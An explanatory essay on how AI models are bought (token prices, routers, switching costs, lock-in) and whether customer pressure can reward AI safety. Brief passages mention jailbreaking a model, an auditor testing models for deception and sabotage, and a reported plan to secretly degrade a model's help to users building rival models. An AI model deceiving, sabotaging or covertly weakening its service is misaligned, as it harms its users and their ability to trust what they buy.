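# Price sensitivity, switching costs and multi-vendor routing as limits on customer pressure over AI safety

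## How AI models are bought and what customer pressure needs to work

Customer pressure is the influence buyers have over a company through what they buy, refuse to buy and demand. In artificial intelligence (AI), the buyers are mostly businesses, such as banks, retailers and software firms. They pay developers like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. If enough of these customers paid extra for safer models, or left developers they thought careless, developers would have a commercial reason to spend more on safety. Whether that happens depends a good deal on how firms pay for models and how easily they can switch to another.

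### Tokens and bills

Most business use of AI models runs through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, call this the most common way for enterprises to adopt such models. The customer rents the model, paying by use, and does not have to train or maintain it. For example, an airline's website can pass a passenger's question to a model and display the reply in its own window without telling the passenger whose model wrote it.

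Developers sell the use of AI models by the token, a small piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, according to the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. They set one price per million input tokens, which the customer sends, and a higher price per million output tokens, which the model produces. Output costs more because a model can process a whole prompt in a single pass but must generate its answer step by step. Many models also produce reasoning tokens before they answer, and the customer pays for those too, so two models with the same price per token can result in quite different bills.

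In late 2026, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its strongest generally available model, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for a top model, according to its product page, *GPT-6 Astra*. It charges large customers 10 cents and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna, a small model that it offers inside its work and coding products. The table applies these rates, and those of a mid-priced Anthropic model, to an hour of coding that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, the quantities in Anthropic's worked example.

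| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Token cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.0125 |

The hundredfold gap between the highest and lowest prices somewhat overstates the possible savings, since a small model fails at some tasks that a large one finishes and may use more tokens trying. Still, a firm that runs a million such sessions a month would pay $1.25 million at the highest price and $12,500 at the lowest, a difference large enough to get a finance director's attention.

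Large customers rarely need to accept the list price. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case and halves its rates for work that can wait. It also discounts input that the model has recently processed, which on Fable 5.2 costs 20 cents per million tokens instead of $8.

Firms can also buy subscriptions for their staff. In June 2026 the technology news site Gizmodo listed OpenAI's Business plan at $30 per user a month, with a negotiated price for the larger Enterprise plan. On some Enterprise agreements, however, OpenAI has replaced its old per-message charges with token rates, so these firms pay by the token for their employees' chats too.

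### Three routes to a purchase

The plainest route is direct: the customer opens an account with the developer, connects its software to the developer's API and pays the developer.

Many companies instead buy through a cloud marketplace, a cloud company's catalogue that offers several developers' models under one contract. Amazon Web Services customers, for example, can get Claude this way. Anthropic prices the tokens, applies any negotiated discount and reports the total to Amazon every hour, and the charge appears as a single extra line on the customer's usual Amazon bill. Large customers often commit to spending a minimum amount with the cloud company over a set period in return for a discount (committed spend), which gives them another reason to buy models there.

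The newest way to buy access is through a model router, software that selects which model answers each request, usually by weighing expected quality against cost. The best known, OpenRouter, offers hundreds of models through one interface and, according to Demirer and colleagues, takes 5.5 per cent when a customer buys credit. Some customers pick the model themselves and use OpenRouter only to buy access in one place, while others leave more of the choice to the software. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, reported that OpenRouter had 8 million users in May 2026 and that Stripe, a payments company, had agreed to buy it for more than $8 billion. Mills also tried a smaller rival and was using a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in under 30 seconds.

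Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, so many companies host the same model and compete on price. A closed model is available only from its developer or the developer's chosen resellers. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost roughly 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores.

Even so, not all buyers choose the lowest price. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, compared hosts of identical open-weight models in the winter of 2024–25. In MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), the cheapest host of one of Meta's Llama models charged $0.20 per million tokens and the most expensive charged $2.90, although switching hosts often meant replacing a few lines of code. Slow or unreliable service from the cheap hosts could explain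 part of the difference, as could existing corporate deals with the expensive ones. List prices also don't show how much traffic the most expensive hosts had. But if changing the code is that easy, customers who stay with an expensive host must do so mostly for other reasons.

### Switching, staying and paying more

In economics, a switching cost is everything a buyer loses or spends by changing vendor, apart from the difference in price. A law firm that moves to a new model must rewrite its instructions, retest the answers and retrain its staff. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces all such costs to investments the buyer has made in one seller and would have to repeat with another. Vendors can add to these costs on purpose. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, lists "artificial" costs, such as losing a repeat-purchase discount, alongside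 the ordinary costs of learning and paperwork.

A buyer is locked in when switching vendors would cost more than it would gain by leaving. For example, a law firm is locked in if another vendor would save it $50,000 over the life of its contract but the move would cost $80,000. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) explains that lock-in gives the vendor power over the customer after the sale, so vendors compete hard for new customers with introductory offers and low prices.

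Multi-homing means using several vendors' models at the same time. A retailer, for example, might use one developer's model to write code and another's to answer customers. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that multi-homing is common among apps on OpenRouter. A multi-homing customer has already done much of the work of switching, because its second vendor is connected and tested.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought for each one per cent change in price. If a developer cuts its price by 10 per cent and customers then buy 15 per cent more tokens, the elasticity is 1.5 (strictly −1.5, since price and quantity move in opposite directions). Elasticity matters for safety because safety measures cost money. At the same elasticity, a measure that raised the price by 4 per cent would reduce the number of tokens sold by about 6 per cent, unless buyers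 thought the measure worth having.

The safety premium is the extra amount a buyer will pay for a safer model that is otherwise equal. If a bank would pay $1.10 for work from the safer of two equally capable models when the other costs $1.00, its safety premium is 10 per cent. Some customers already pay a similar premium. Anthropic and OpenAI charge 10 per cent more to process a customer's data in a chosen region, and a customer that pays this surcharge to protect its data is paying for a kind of safety, though one that benefits the customer itself.

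### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a dissatisfied customer can leave, which he called exit, or complain and bargain, which he called voice. For a business that buys AI models, exit may only require changing a setting in a router. Voice tends to happen in contract talks, where a large customer can ask for test results or a promise about how the developer will handle the customer's data.

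A developer has more reason to heed a complaint (voice) when the customer could plausibly leave (exit). But where leaving is easy, the customers who might have complained have often already left. The developer also learns little from their departure, because a fall in token sales looks the same whether customers left over safety, speed or a rival's discount.

*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) tested part of this theory on messages that passengers posted to large American airlines. Passengers posted more when service got worse, and the paper's model implies that voice is more likely to emerge in concentrated markets, where a few sellers dominate. Airline passengers are very different from corporate software buyers, but if the result carries over, voice should be most common among customers who need one of the few strongest models, and exit among those whose work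 many cheap models could do.

### Safety for whom

"Safety" covers two kinds of protection, which buyers want for very different reasons. Safety for the buyer protects the customer. It includes keeping a travel agency's chatbot from inventing legal advice about cancellations, and keeping a coding assistant from being tricked by a stranger into leaking company files. Safety for others mostly protects people outside the sale. It includes safeguards that stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon or create sexual images of a person without consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses such images to illustrate harms that the company behind the product does not bear.

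The selfish case for paying for the buyer's own protection is simple enough to write as a formula. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells to several competing firms, with travel agencies as the example. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

*c = a + b / n^β*

where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data behind the model, *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the penalty from accidents, and *β* sets how fast training shrinks that penalty. With *β* at one half, four times the data halves the penalty. Safer models therefore save the firms money, the firms will pay more for access, and the developer profits from safety even though, in the basic version of the model, accidents never touch its own reputation. It may still invest too little, because bargaining leaves it with only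 part of the saving.

The formula includes only accidents that harm the buyer, through lost reputation or a regulator's penalty. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency gains almost nothing from a safeguard against biological weapons, since it was never going to build one and would bear only a small share of the harm if somebody else did. If two models answer its customers equally well and one costs 5 per cent more because of that safeguard, a purely self-interested agency will buy the cheaper one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make the same point about car brakes in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Brake failure can injure pedestrians who had no part in the purchase, and companies will tend to spend too little on preventing such harm.

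If a court made the agency liable for harm to outsiders, protecting them would also protect the agency. But safety for the buyer and safety for others can also conflict. Anthropic by default keeps data from Fable models for 30 days to monitor for misuse, while some customers want their vendor to keep none. Anthropic has planned a system that monitors data held in the customer's own storage, and until it is ready, eligible customers can keep using Fable 5.2 with zero retention.

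### What pressure requires

For customers to push a developer towards safety, four things must hold together:

1. Some buyers care about the safety in question.
2. They can tell safer vendors from less safe ones.
3. They can leave, or bargain with a credible threat of leaving.
4. The developer loses more by ignoring them than by complying.

Askell and colleagues describe how customer pressure works in ordinary product markets, where informed customers who prefer safer goods refuse to buy dangerous ones or pay less for them, which reduces the maker's profits. They doubt that buyers of AI would have the information they need. An airline passenger cannot inspect flight software, and a company that buys a neural network has little more ability to inspect it. Buyers can learn about some failures from experience. A retailer, for example, will soon hear about it if its chatbot promises refunds it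 should not, but it will not learn from its own use whether the same model helped a stranger attack a hospital's computers.

Switching developers over safety only helps if a safer one is available. Routers make it easy for worried customers to drop a careless developer, but they also make it easy for customers indifferent to safety to leave a careful developer whose model costs a little more. A developer deciding whether to meet a safety demand has to consider both groups, along with the expense of the measure, any customers it annoys and any delay it causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

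Observers disagree about how often the market meets these conditions. Some think price determines which model customers use, and that no developer can charge extra for safety once software can route work to the cheapest adequate model. Others think business buyers do pay for safety, because they bear the consequences of errors, leaks and lawsuits. A third group thinks lock-in matters more than price, but its members disagree about whether lock-in removes customers' leverage or gives developers room to spend on safety.

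## The case that price decides and safety cannot earn a premium

People who think price determines which model customers use found plenty of evidence in the summer of 2026, when many companies were trying to cut their AI bills. In a *Wall Street Journal* report of 24 July, Marty Kausas, chief executive of the customer-support software company Pylon, said, "There's zero loyalty that I'm seeing." *A million words costs $50 from Anthropic and 87 cents from DeepSeek*, a Next Web article that relays the *Journal*'s interviews, reports that one vendor had given Pylon about $1.6 million in free tokens that year, which vendors would have little reason to do if they could count on their customers to stay.

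Mike Saeks of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, told the *Journal* that using a top model for ordinary work was like driving a Lamborghini to buy milk. In 凤凰网's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, Saeks adds that the best model for a given task used to change every few months and now seems to change several times a week. Cursor put the cost of building a web browser at just over $10,000 with one of OpenAI's models alone, and at $1,339 with the work split between its own model and one of Anthropic's. Cursor stands to gain when customers mix models because its software works with every vendor's, as the *Journal* noted in the opening reproduced in OODA Loop's *Corporate America Has Suddenly Decided to Stop Blowing Money on AI*.

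Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Flo Crivello moved all the traffic of Lindy, a startup that makes AI assistants, from Anthropic to DeepSeek, and told NPR it was a "very, very simple business decision" (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*). Older and larger companies have switched too. Thomson Reuters moved document review from Anthropic's Claude to a model it had built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, according to Fortune (*Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, 2026).

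None of these executives was talking about safety. They may have thought the models were equally safe, or never considered the question. They were also responding to very large price gaps, and a buyer who switches to save 90 per cent might not switch to save 5 per cent. Their remarks show that business customers will switch vendors to save money, but the conclusion that safety can't earn a premium also needs an economic argument.

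### How rivals undercut a careful vendor

The argument starts from the claim that AI models are becoming a commodity, which buyers choose on price because one seller's version is as good as another's. The technology analyst Benedict Evans writes in *Ways to think about token pricing* that "every dynamic we can see" points towards developers becoming low-margin suppliers of infrastructure. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson calls a similar case against the developers' profits legitimate.

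The reasoning behind such forecasts is known as the Bertrand paradox, in which competition between only two sellers is enough to eliminate their profit. Take two developers with equally good models, each of which spends $1.00 on computing to complete a task. If both charge $1.30, they share the customers. Either could charge $1.29 and win nearly all of them, giving up a cent per task to nearly double its sales. The other then has the same reason to charge $1.28. The cuts stop only at $1.00, because any further cut would lose money on every sale.

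Most markets escape this, because products differ or sellers can't serve everyone. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that selling access to models comes unusually close to the textbook conditions:

- At least three companies make leading models that perform alike, and hundreds of public benchmarks let buyers see it.
- Techniques spread quickly, so the developers have similar costs.
- Any vendor can serve the whole market, whereas a railway often had a local monopoly.
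- Vendors can change prices freely, and competition from slightly weaker models makes it hard for them to keep prices high by agreement.
- Routing tools remove most of the work of switching.

Open-weight models also push prices down. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* points out that once a buyer can run an equivalent model on its own hardware, no vendor can charge much for that capability.

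Suppose one of the two developers adopts a safety measure that raises its cost per task by 10 per cent, to $1.10, while its rival still spends $1.00. Customers need 10 million tasks a month whatever the price, and both developers set prices in whole cents. The table shows what happens when customers will pay nothing, 3 cents or 12 cents extra per task for the safer model, and when a rule forces both developers to adopt the measure.

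| Situation | Winning price | Who gets the work | Winner's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety premium | $1.09 | Careless vendor | $900,000 |
| Premium of 3 cents | $1.06 | Careless vendor | $600,000 |
| Premium of 12 cents | $1.11 | Careful vendor | $100,000 |
| Rule binds both vendors | $1.10 | Shared | None |

If buyers pay no premium for safety, the careless vendor can charge a cent less than the careful vendor's cost per task and take the whole market. The careful vendor could match that price, but it would lose money on every task, and the careless vendor could still go lower. If buyers will pay 3 cents more for the safety measure, the careless vendor earns less but still wins the market. The careful vendor survives only if buyers value the measure at more than it costs to provide.

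Developers do not yet sell at cost, however. Evans cites reports that they keep 40 to 50 per cent of what customers pay after the cost of running the models. At 45 per cent, a vendor that charges $1.00 spends 55 cents. A safety measure that raised its costs by a tenth would add 5.5 cents, which the vendor could cover from its margin without raising its price. But Evans expects the shortage of computing power that supports these margins to ease. The margins also exclude the cost of training the next model, which he says is far larger than revenue.

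The example treats safety as a cost of each task, which fits a filter that checks every request. Testing a model before release is a fixed cost that doesn't grow with the number of tasks sold, so a rival that skips the tests saves nothing on each task. But a vendor that charges only what each task costs to run earns nothing towards its fixed costs. It would have to pay for the tests with investors' money or profits from another business, which it also needs for training.

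### Safety that buyers cannot see

The buyers discussed so far knew which vendor was careful. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what can happen when buyers don't know, with used cars as his main example. A buyer who can't tell a sound car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only what a car of average quality is worth. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on offer falls.

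The same thing can happen to a bank that does want safety. Say it would pay $1.16 per task for a model it knew to be safe and $1.00 for one it knew to be careless. If half the vendors are careful and the bank can't tell which, it will offer about $1.08. The careful vendors, whose costs are $1.10, drop out. The bank realises that only careless vendors remain and lowers its offer to $1.00. It ends up with a careless vendor even though it would have paid 6 cents more than safe work costs.

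*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for products whose quality the buyer can't judge even after buying them, unlike a used car, where faults show up once the buyer has driven it for a while. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts them with clothes, which a shopper can inspect before buying, and wine, which a drinker can judge on tasting. Car repair is a standard case. In an example from *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, a mechanic replaces brake shoes that were sound, and the new ones work just as they would have if the old ones had been worn out.

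Much of AI safety is hard for buyers to measure, including some of the safety that protects them. If one model leaked confidential data once in 10 million requests and another once in 100 million, a firm sending 100,000 requests a year would wait a century, on average, for the worse model's first leak. The same firm could compare the two models' speed and coding ability in an afternoon. Vendors therefore have more to gain from improving what buyers can measure.

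Narayanan and Kapur draw a different lesson from credence goods, suggesting that when clients can't check the quality of a service, as with lawyers and consultants, they rely on reputation and trust, which weakens price competition. Their point is about the quality of a model's writing and judgement, but a reputation for safety might also shield a developer from price competition. A sceptic can answer that a developer's reputation suffers only from failures that come to light. In a laboratory experiment on credence goods, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter found that letting sellers build reputations had little effect, while making them liable for inadequate service had a large one. However, the participants were playing for small sums, and a corporate buyer can hire experts to investigate its vendors.

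### Leaving safety to other buyers

Even if customers had perfect information, there would still be a problem with safety that protects other people. When a safeguard protects the customers themselves, they can all gain from paying for it. Suppose a developer with 1,000 equal customers spends $50 million a year on a safeguard against cyberattacks, which adds $50,000 to each customer's bill. If the safeguard prevents $100 million a year in expected losses that those customers would have borne equally, each avoids $100,000 in losses and ends up $50,000 better off.

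But a customer that moves to a cheaper vendor saves $50,000. If the developer then cuts the safeguard by a thousandth, the departing customer's expected losses rise by only about $100. The safeguard protects it from attacks by other people, so it benefits whichever vendor it uses. Economists call this free-riding. All 1,000 customers can make the same calculation, and if they all leave, the safeguard loses its funding.

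Real buyers have even less reason to pay, because much of the harm would fall on people who are not customers. The safeguard may also achieve less than its price suggests, since an attacker turned away by one developer can try another's model. The incentive is stronger for a buyer large enough to bear much of the harm itself. A national government that buys models for its offices would also have to deal with the aftermath of an attack on its hospitals, so it has some reason to pay for safeguards that a travel agency would skip.

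### What would make the argument fail

The undercutting argument depends on the models being equally good, and some buyers think they are not. Jon Gordner, whose startup Comment.io makes a writing tool for programmers and AI agents, told NPR that a cheaper model isn't worth having if his team must spend two or three weeks fixing its mistakes. Shopify allows its engineers to use only the leading models, according to Gizmodo's *Tokenmaxxing Didn't Die, It Mutated*. If customers will pay 12 cents more per task for a developer's model because it does better work, the developer can afford a safety measure that costs 10 cents per task, even if those customers don't care about safety.

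Evans replies that such leads don't last. In *How will OpenAI compete?* he counts about half a dozen organisations with roughly equivalent models and knows of no way for one of them to pull permanently ahead. In his newsletter of 12 July 2026, he reports that OpenAI caught up with Anthropic's Fable within a couple of weeks. If he is right, a developer that funds safety with what its lead earns has to keep regaining that lead, which is a reason to release models quickly. The lead earns nothing where an older model is good enough. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' requests.

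Certification could deal with hidden quality. Akerlof describes how guarantees, brand names and licences let buyers recognise good products, and a trusted auditor might do the same for AI models. In the bank's case, a reliable certificate that cost less than 6 cents per task would bring the careful vendors back. Certification would do much less for safety that protects people other than the buyer, because a buyer that expects other customers to pay for a safeguard can trust the certificate and still choose the cheaper model.

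Liability raises the careless vendor's costs. If that vendor expected to pay 10 cents per task in damages, its price advantage would disappear, and buyers would not need to know or care about safety. This works only if courts can trace the harm to a particular model and the company can pay. A small firm hosting an open-weight model might go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims of a major attack, so it has less to fear from a lawsuit than a large developer does.

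A rule that binds every vendor removes the careless vendor's price advantage, as the last row of the table shows. Both developers spend and charge $1.10, so the customers pay for the measure. Someone who accepts the undercutting argument can consistently support such a rule, because the argument concerns what a vendor can afford to do alone. But if the rule leaves out foreign developers or the hosts of open-weight models, they can undercut the vendors it binds, as the careless vendor does in the example. A voluntary agreement among the leading developers is less effective still, because vendors of slightly weaker models would stay outside it and undercut them. Narayanan and Kapur give the same reason for doubting that the leading developers could fix prices.

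Safety might also be profitable even if customers pay no premium for it. Thompson thinks it helps Anthropic attract researchers who want to work on powerful AI and believe in its dangers. Anthropic also gives safety as its reason for keeping customers' data for 30 days, and he suspects that the company will eventually train on that data. If customers put up with such policies, Anthropic profits from its concern for safety. A developer would then have a commercial reason to invest in safety, but that reason would not come from its customers, and it would favour measures that suit the business anyway.

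## The case that business buyers pay for safety

Anthropic's leaders think customers give developers a commercial reason to invest in safety, because businesses dislike risk. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, made this argument to Stanford business students in a 2026 interview (McDowell, 2026). She said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and that no business wants a model that makes more things up or gives harmful answers. In her view, safety and commercial success were "100% in alignment" until recently.

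In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) reports a similar account from Nick Johnston of Salesforce, the business-software company. Johnston said that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its rivals. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support their view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kahn that selling to businesses also gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers, because companies that depend on advertising gain from making their products addictive.

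### When the dearer model costs less

A company that deploys a model pays for many of its mistakes. If a bank's chatbot reveals one customer's account details to another, the bank has to compensate the customer, deal with the regulator and read about itself in the newspapers. So it should compare models on their full expected cost:

*expected cost = token bill + (chance of an incident × cost of an incident)*

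Suppose that, for the same amount of work, a cheap model costs the bank $400,000 a year in tokens and a more dependable one costs $1 million. The bank puts the chance of a serious incident in any year at 5 per cent with the cheap model and 1 per cent with the dependable one. An incident would cost $20 million if the model were answering customers, but only $2 million if it were summarising internal meetings. (All these figures are invented.)

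| Use and model | Token bill | Expected incident loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers, cheap model | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Answering customers, dependable model | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Summarising meetings, cheap model | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Summarising meetings, dependable model | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $1,020,000 |

The dependable model saves the bank $200,000 a year on answering customers, although its tokens cost two and a half times as much. The bank would pay up to $1.2 million for it, three times the cheap model's price. The bank should buy the cheap model for meeting summaries, but even there it would pay up to 20 per cent more for safety. A developer whose safety measure added 10 per cent to its costs could pass that increase on. The same company can move a lot of work to cheap models and still pay for safety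 where mistakes are expensive.

Some buyers would pay more than these sums suggest. A bank that fears a $20 million loss may pay extra to avoid it, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than the insurer expects to pay out. But a startup with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so cutting the risk by four percentage points is worth at most about $40,000 to it. That could help explain why banks and hospitals ask for security while startups switch to DeepSeek.

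The bank could also reduce its risk without buying the dependable model. If a $150,000 filter halved the cheap model's risk, the expected cost of answering customers would fall to $1.05 million, less than with the dependable model. The developer's safety work therefore competes with filters, human reviewers and anything else that prevents the same accidents.

Serious incidents are also too rare for the bank to estimate their probabilities well from experience, so it has to trust outside tests or the vendor's reputation.

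### Safeguards that also protect outsiders

The bank in this example is only protecting itself, but the same safeguards may protect other people too. Kahn reports that many business customers find Claude harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its restrictions) than other models. A jailbroken model might reveal company secrets, which would hurt the customer, or explain how to make a biological weapon, which could hurt anyone. Anthropic uses additional AI models to check prompts for jailbreak attempts and monitor Claude's replies. A bank that pays for protection against leaks therefore helps fund work that also makes Claude less useful to terrorists.

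Customers can also lose service when a developer fails to protect outsiders. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to a company statement that Stratechery reproduced. Businesses that had built products on Fable lost the model because of what someone else might do with it. Buyers who expect more such orders have a selfish reason to prefer a developer with strong safeguards. But Anthropic said that other public models could find the same software flaws as jailbroken Fable without being jailbroken themselves, so buyers may not have been able to predict which developer the government would act against.

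Customers gain less from safety when it requires delay. Daniela Amodei told the Stanford students that a "tension" was emerging between Anthropic's need for more time to understand the risks of its newest models and customers' desire to have them immediately. The company had held back its Mythos-class model because of the danger of cyberattacks, and she said it was uncomfortable to tell customers they couldn't have it. By her account, Anthropic made that decision because of its mission, and the customers would have preferred to get the model.

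### The race to the top

Anthropic also hopes to change its rivals' behaviour through what it calls a race to the top. A developer shows that it can build leading models while taking safety seriously, customers come to prefer it, and competitors have to become safer to keep up. The first developer then loses its advantage and must improve again to regain it. Competition therefore spreads safety measures instead of removing them, as it does in the undercutting argument. If customers drive the race, it works only for measures that they value at more than the cost.

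Dario Amodei's main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which committed the company to stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. He said at a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that the other companies followed within a few months. In a conversation among the founders that Anthropic published, one of them said the policy also makes safety "a product requirement" inside the company, because it can block a team's plans.

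*Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition gets some faults fixed, because developers hurry to repair untrustworthy models when customers complain. But Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic in publishing a safety framework, and pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer is safe enough. Nor does such copying show that customers were responsible. Developers might have published frameworks to please governments or their own staff, and it's hard to imagine many buyers of customer-service software reading one.

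There is better evidence that models can become safer while developers compete. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, describes Petri, an automated auditor that tests whether models deceive, sabotage or otherwise misbehave in realistic conversations. Misbehaviour fell sharply over 2025, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not xAI. Rinehart credits the pressure to release new models, which gave developers a strong incentive to build better safety tools. Customers presumably prefer models that don't deceive them, but Rinehart gives no evidence about what they paid. Developers may also have made their models safer because they finally had a good test to work against.

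In February 2026 Anthropic loosened a safety policy that its rivals were supposed to copy. It had promised to delay AI development that might be dangerous, but said it would no longer always do so, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026). In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which has long warned about unregulated AI, said that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He thinks they should have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. The change suggests that customers weren't paying Anthropic enough to make the promise easy to keep. But it is poor evidence about whether customers pay for reliability, because a delay mostly protects people who aren't customers.

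### Safety without a premium

Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery that safety could help Anthropic keep customers, besides helping it recruit researchers and justify keeping data. He says a developer can avoid becoming an interchangeable supplier by owning the products people work in, because customers find those harder to leave. He expects Anthropic to restrict its API in the name of safety while steering users towards its own tools.

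He thinks the justifications work because Anthropic sincerely believes them, and that this belief has spared it the internal conflict that drove so many researchers away from OpenAI. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users and has often been right.

The more customers depend on Anthropic's products, the harder they will find it to object to what it does for safety. In Thompson's most awkward example, Anthropic planned a safeguard that would make Fable worse at helping users develop rival frontier models, without telling them. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It then backed down and agreed to tell users when it handed such a request to a different model. A bank that pays more for a dependable model would hardly want one that its developer might secretly weaken. If Anthropic uses safety to gain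 control over its customers, it could lose the trust that makes them willing to pay for safety.

### The seller's interest

Many of the people who say that safety sells stand to gain from saying it. Anthropic is the obvious case, but Salesforce has an interest too, as Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) lists it among the companies that had invested in Anthropic. Menlo Ventures is also an investor. Its survey put Anthropic's share of the enterprise market at about a third and OpenAI's at 25 per cent, but OpenAI disputes the survey's reliability.

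At the Council on Foreign Relations, the host suggested to Dario Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. Amodei replied that Anthropic had spent about four years studying the inner workings of models when the research had no commercial value, and had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. These are good reasons to think that Anthropic is sincere, but they count against the idea that safety is profitable. Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

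The case also depends on what Anthropic means by safety. Kahn concludes that Claude has won business customers largely by doing better work, particularly in coding. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, says that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. If that counts as safety, then customers do pay for safety, but a developer could sell that kind of reliability while doing nothing about the risk of biological weapons.

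Anthropic's share prospectus deserves more weight than an interview because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic presents its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It also lists the risk of losing customers because it insisted on a safeguard. It refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases, give them up or demand extra protection in their contracts.

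A catastrophe would presumably cost Anthropic far more. The company warns that the insurance industry may be unable to cover one, which gives it a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe, whatever its customers want. But the prospectus is mainly about losses to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. By his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A developer would have less need to wait for its rivals if it were confident that customers would reward its caution.

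### Evidence from someone other than the seller

Sales figures can't show how much business buyers value safety, because a developer's safety, quality and prices often change together. For example, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. He points to rivals' better models and Fable's data-retention rules, and mentions claims that demand is usually weak in those months.

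Purchasing records would be more useful. Researchers could look at contracts for which a company had scored several models on price, quality and safety, and count how often it paid more for the safer of two equally capable models. If companies wouldn't share these records, researchers could ask purchasing managers to choose between hypothetical models with randomly varied prices and safety histories. But people tend to overstate what they would pay when the money isn't real, so the resulting estimates of how much more they would pay for safety would probably be too high.

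An unexpected test result might reveal more. Suppose an independent laboratory finds that one developer's model leaks data far more often than anyone thought, while its price and abilities stay the same. If buyers care and can leave, the model's share of their spending should fall. Insurers could help estimate the probabilities that the bank is missing. An insurer that charged the bank $300,000 less for using one model than another would be pricing the difference in risk, and would lose money if it got that price wrong.

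These tests would show that customers pay for other people's safety only if the safeguard did nothing for the buyer. The most convincing evidence would be companies continuing to pay 5 per cent more for a model with strong protection against biological misuse, knowing that a cheaper one would serve them just as well.

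## The case that lock-in matters more than price, and two opposite conclusions from it

Customers can reward low prices or good safety only if they can switch vendors. Some analysts think large companies are losing that ability because they are building AI so deeply into their work that neither a cheaper rival nor a troubling safety report would make them leave quickly.

Harrison Rolfes, who covers Anthropic for the research firm PitchBook, told Tom Lauricella in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic needs to integrate with its clients until it is "almost impossible to switch". In a June note to investors, *Anthropic* (2026), Rolfes argues that this is already happening with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which customers have connected to the systems they use to test and release software. Rolfes estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months,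 whereas switching costs persist. Rolfes also estimates that customers who a year ago paid Anthropic $100 now pay at least $140.

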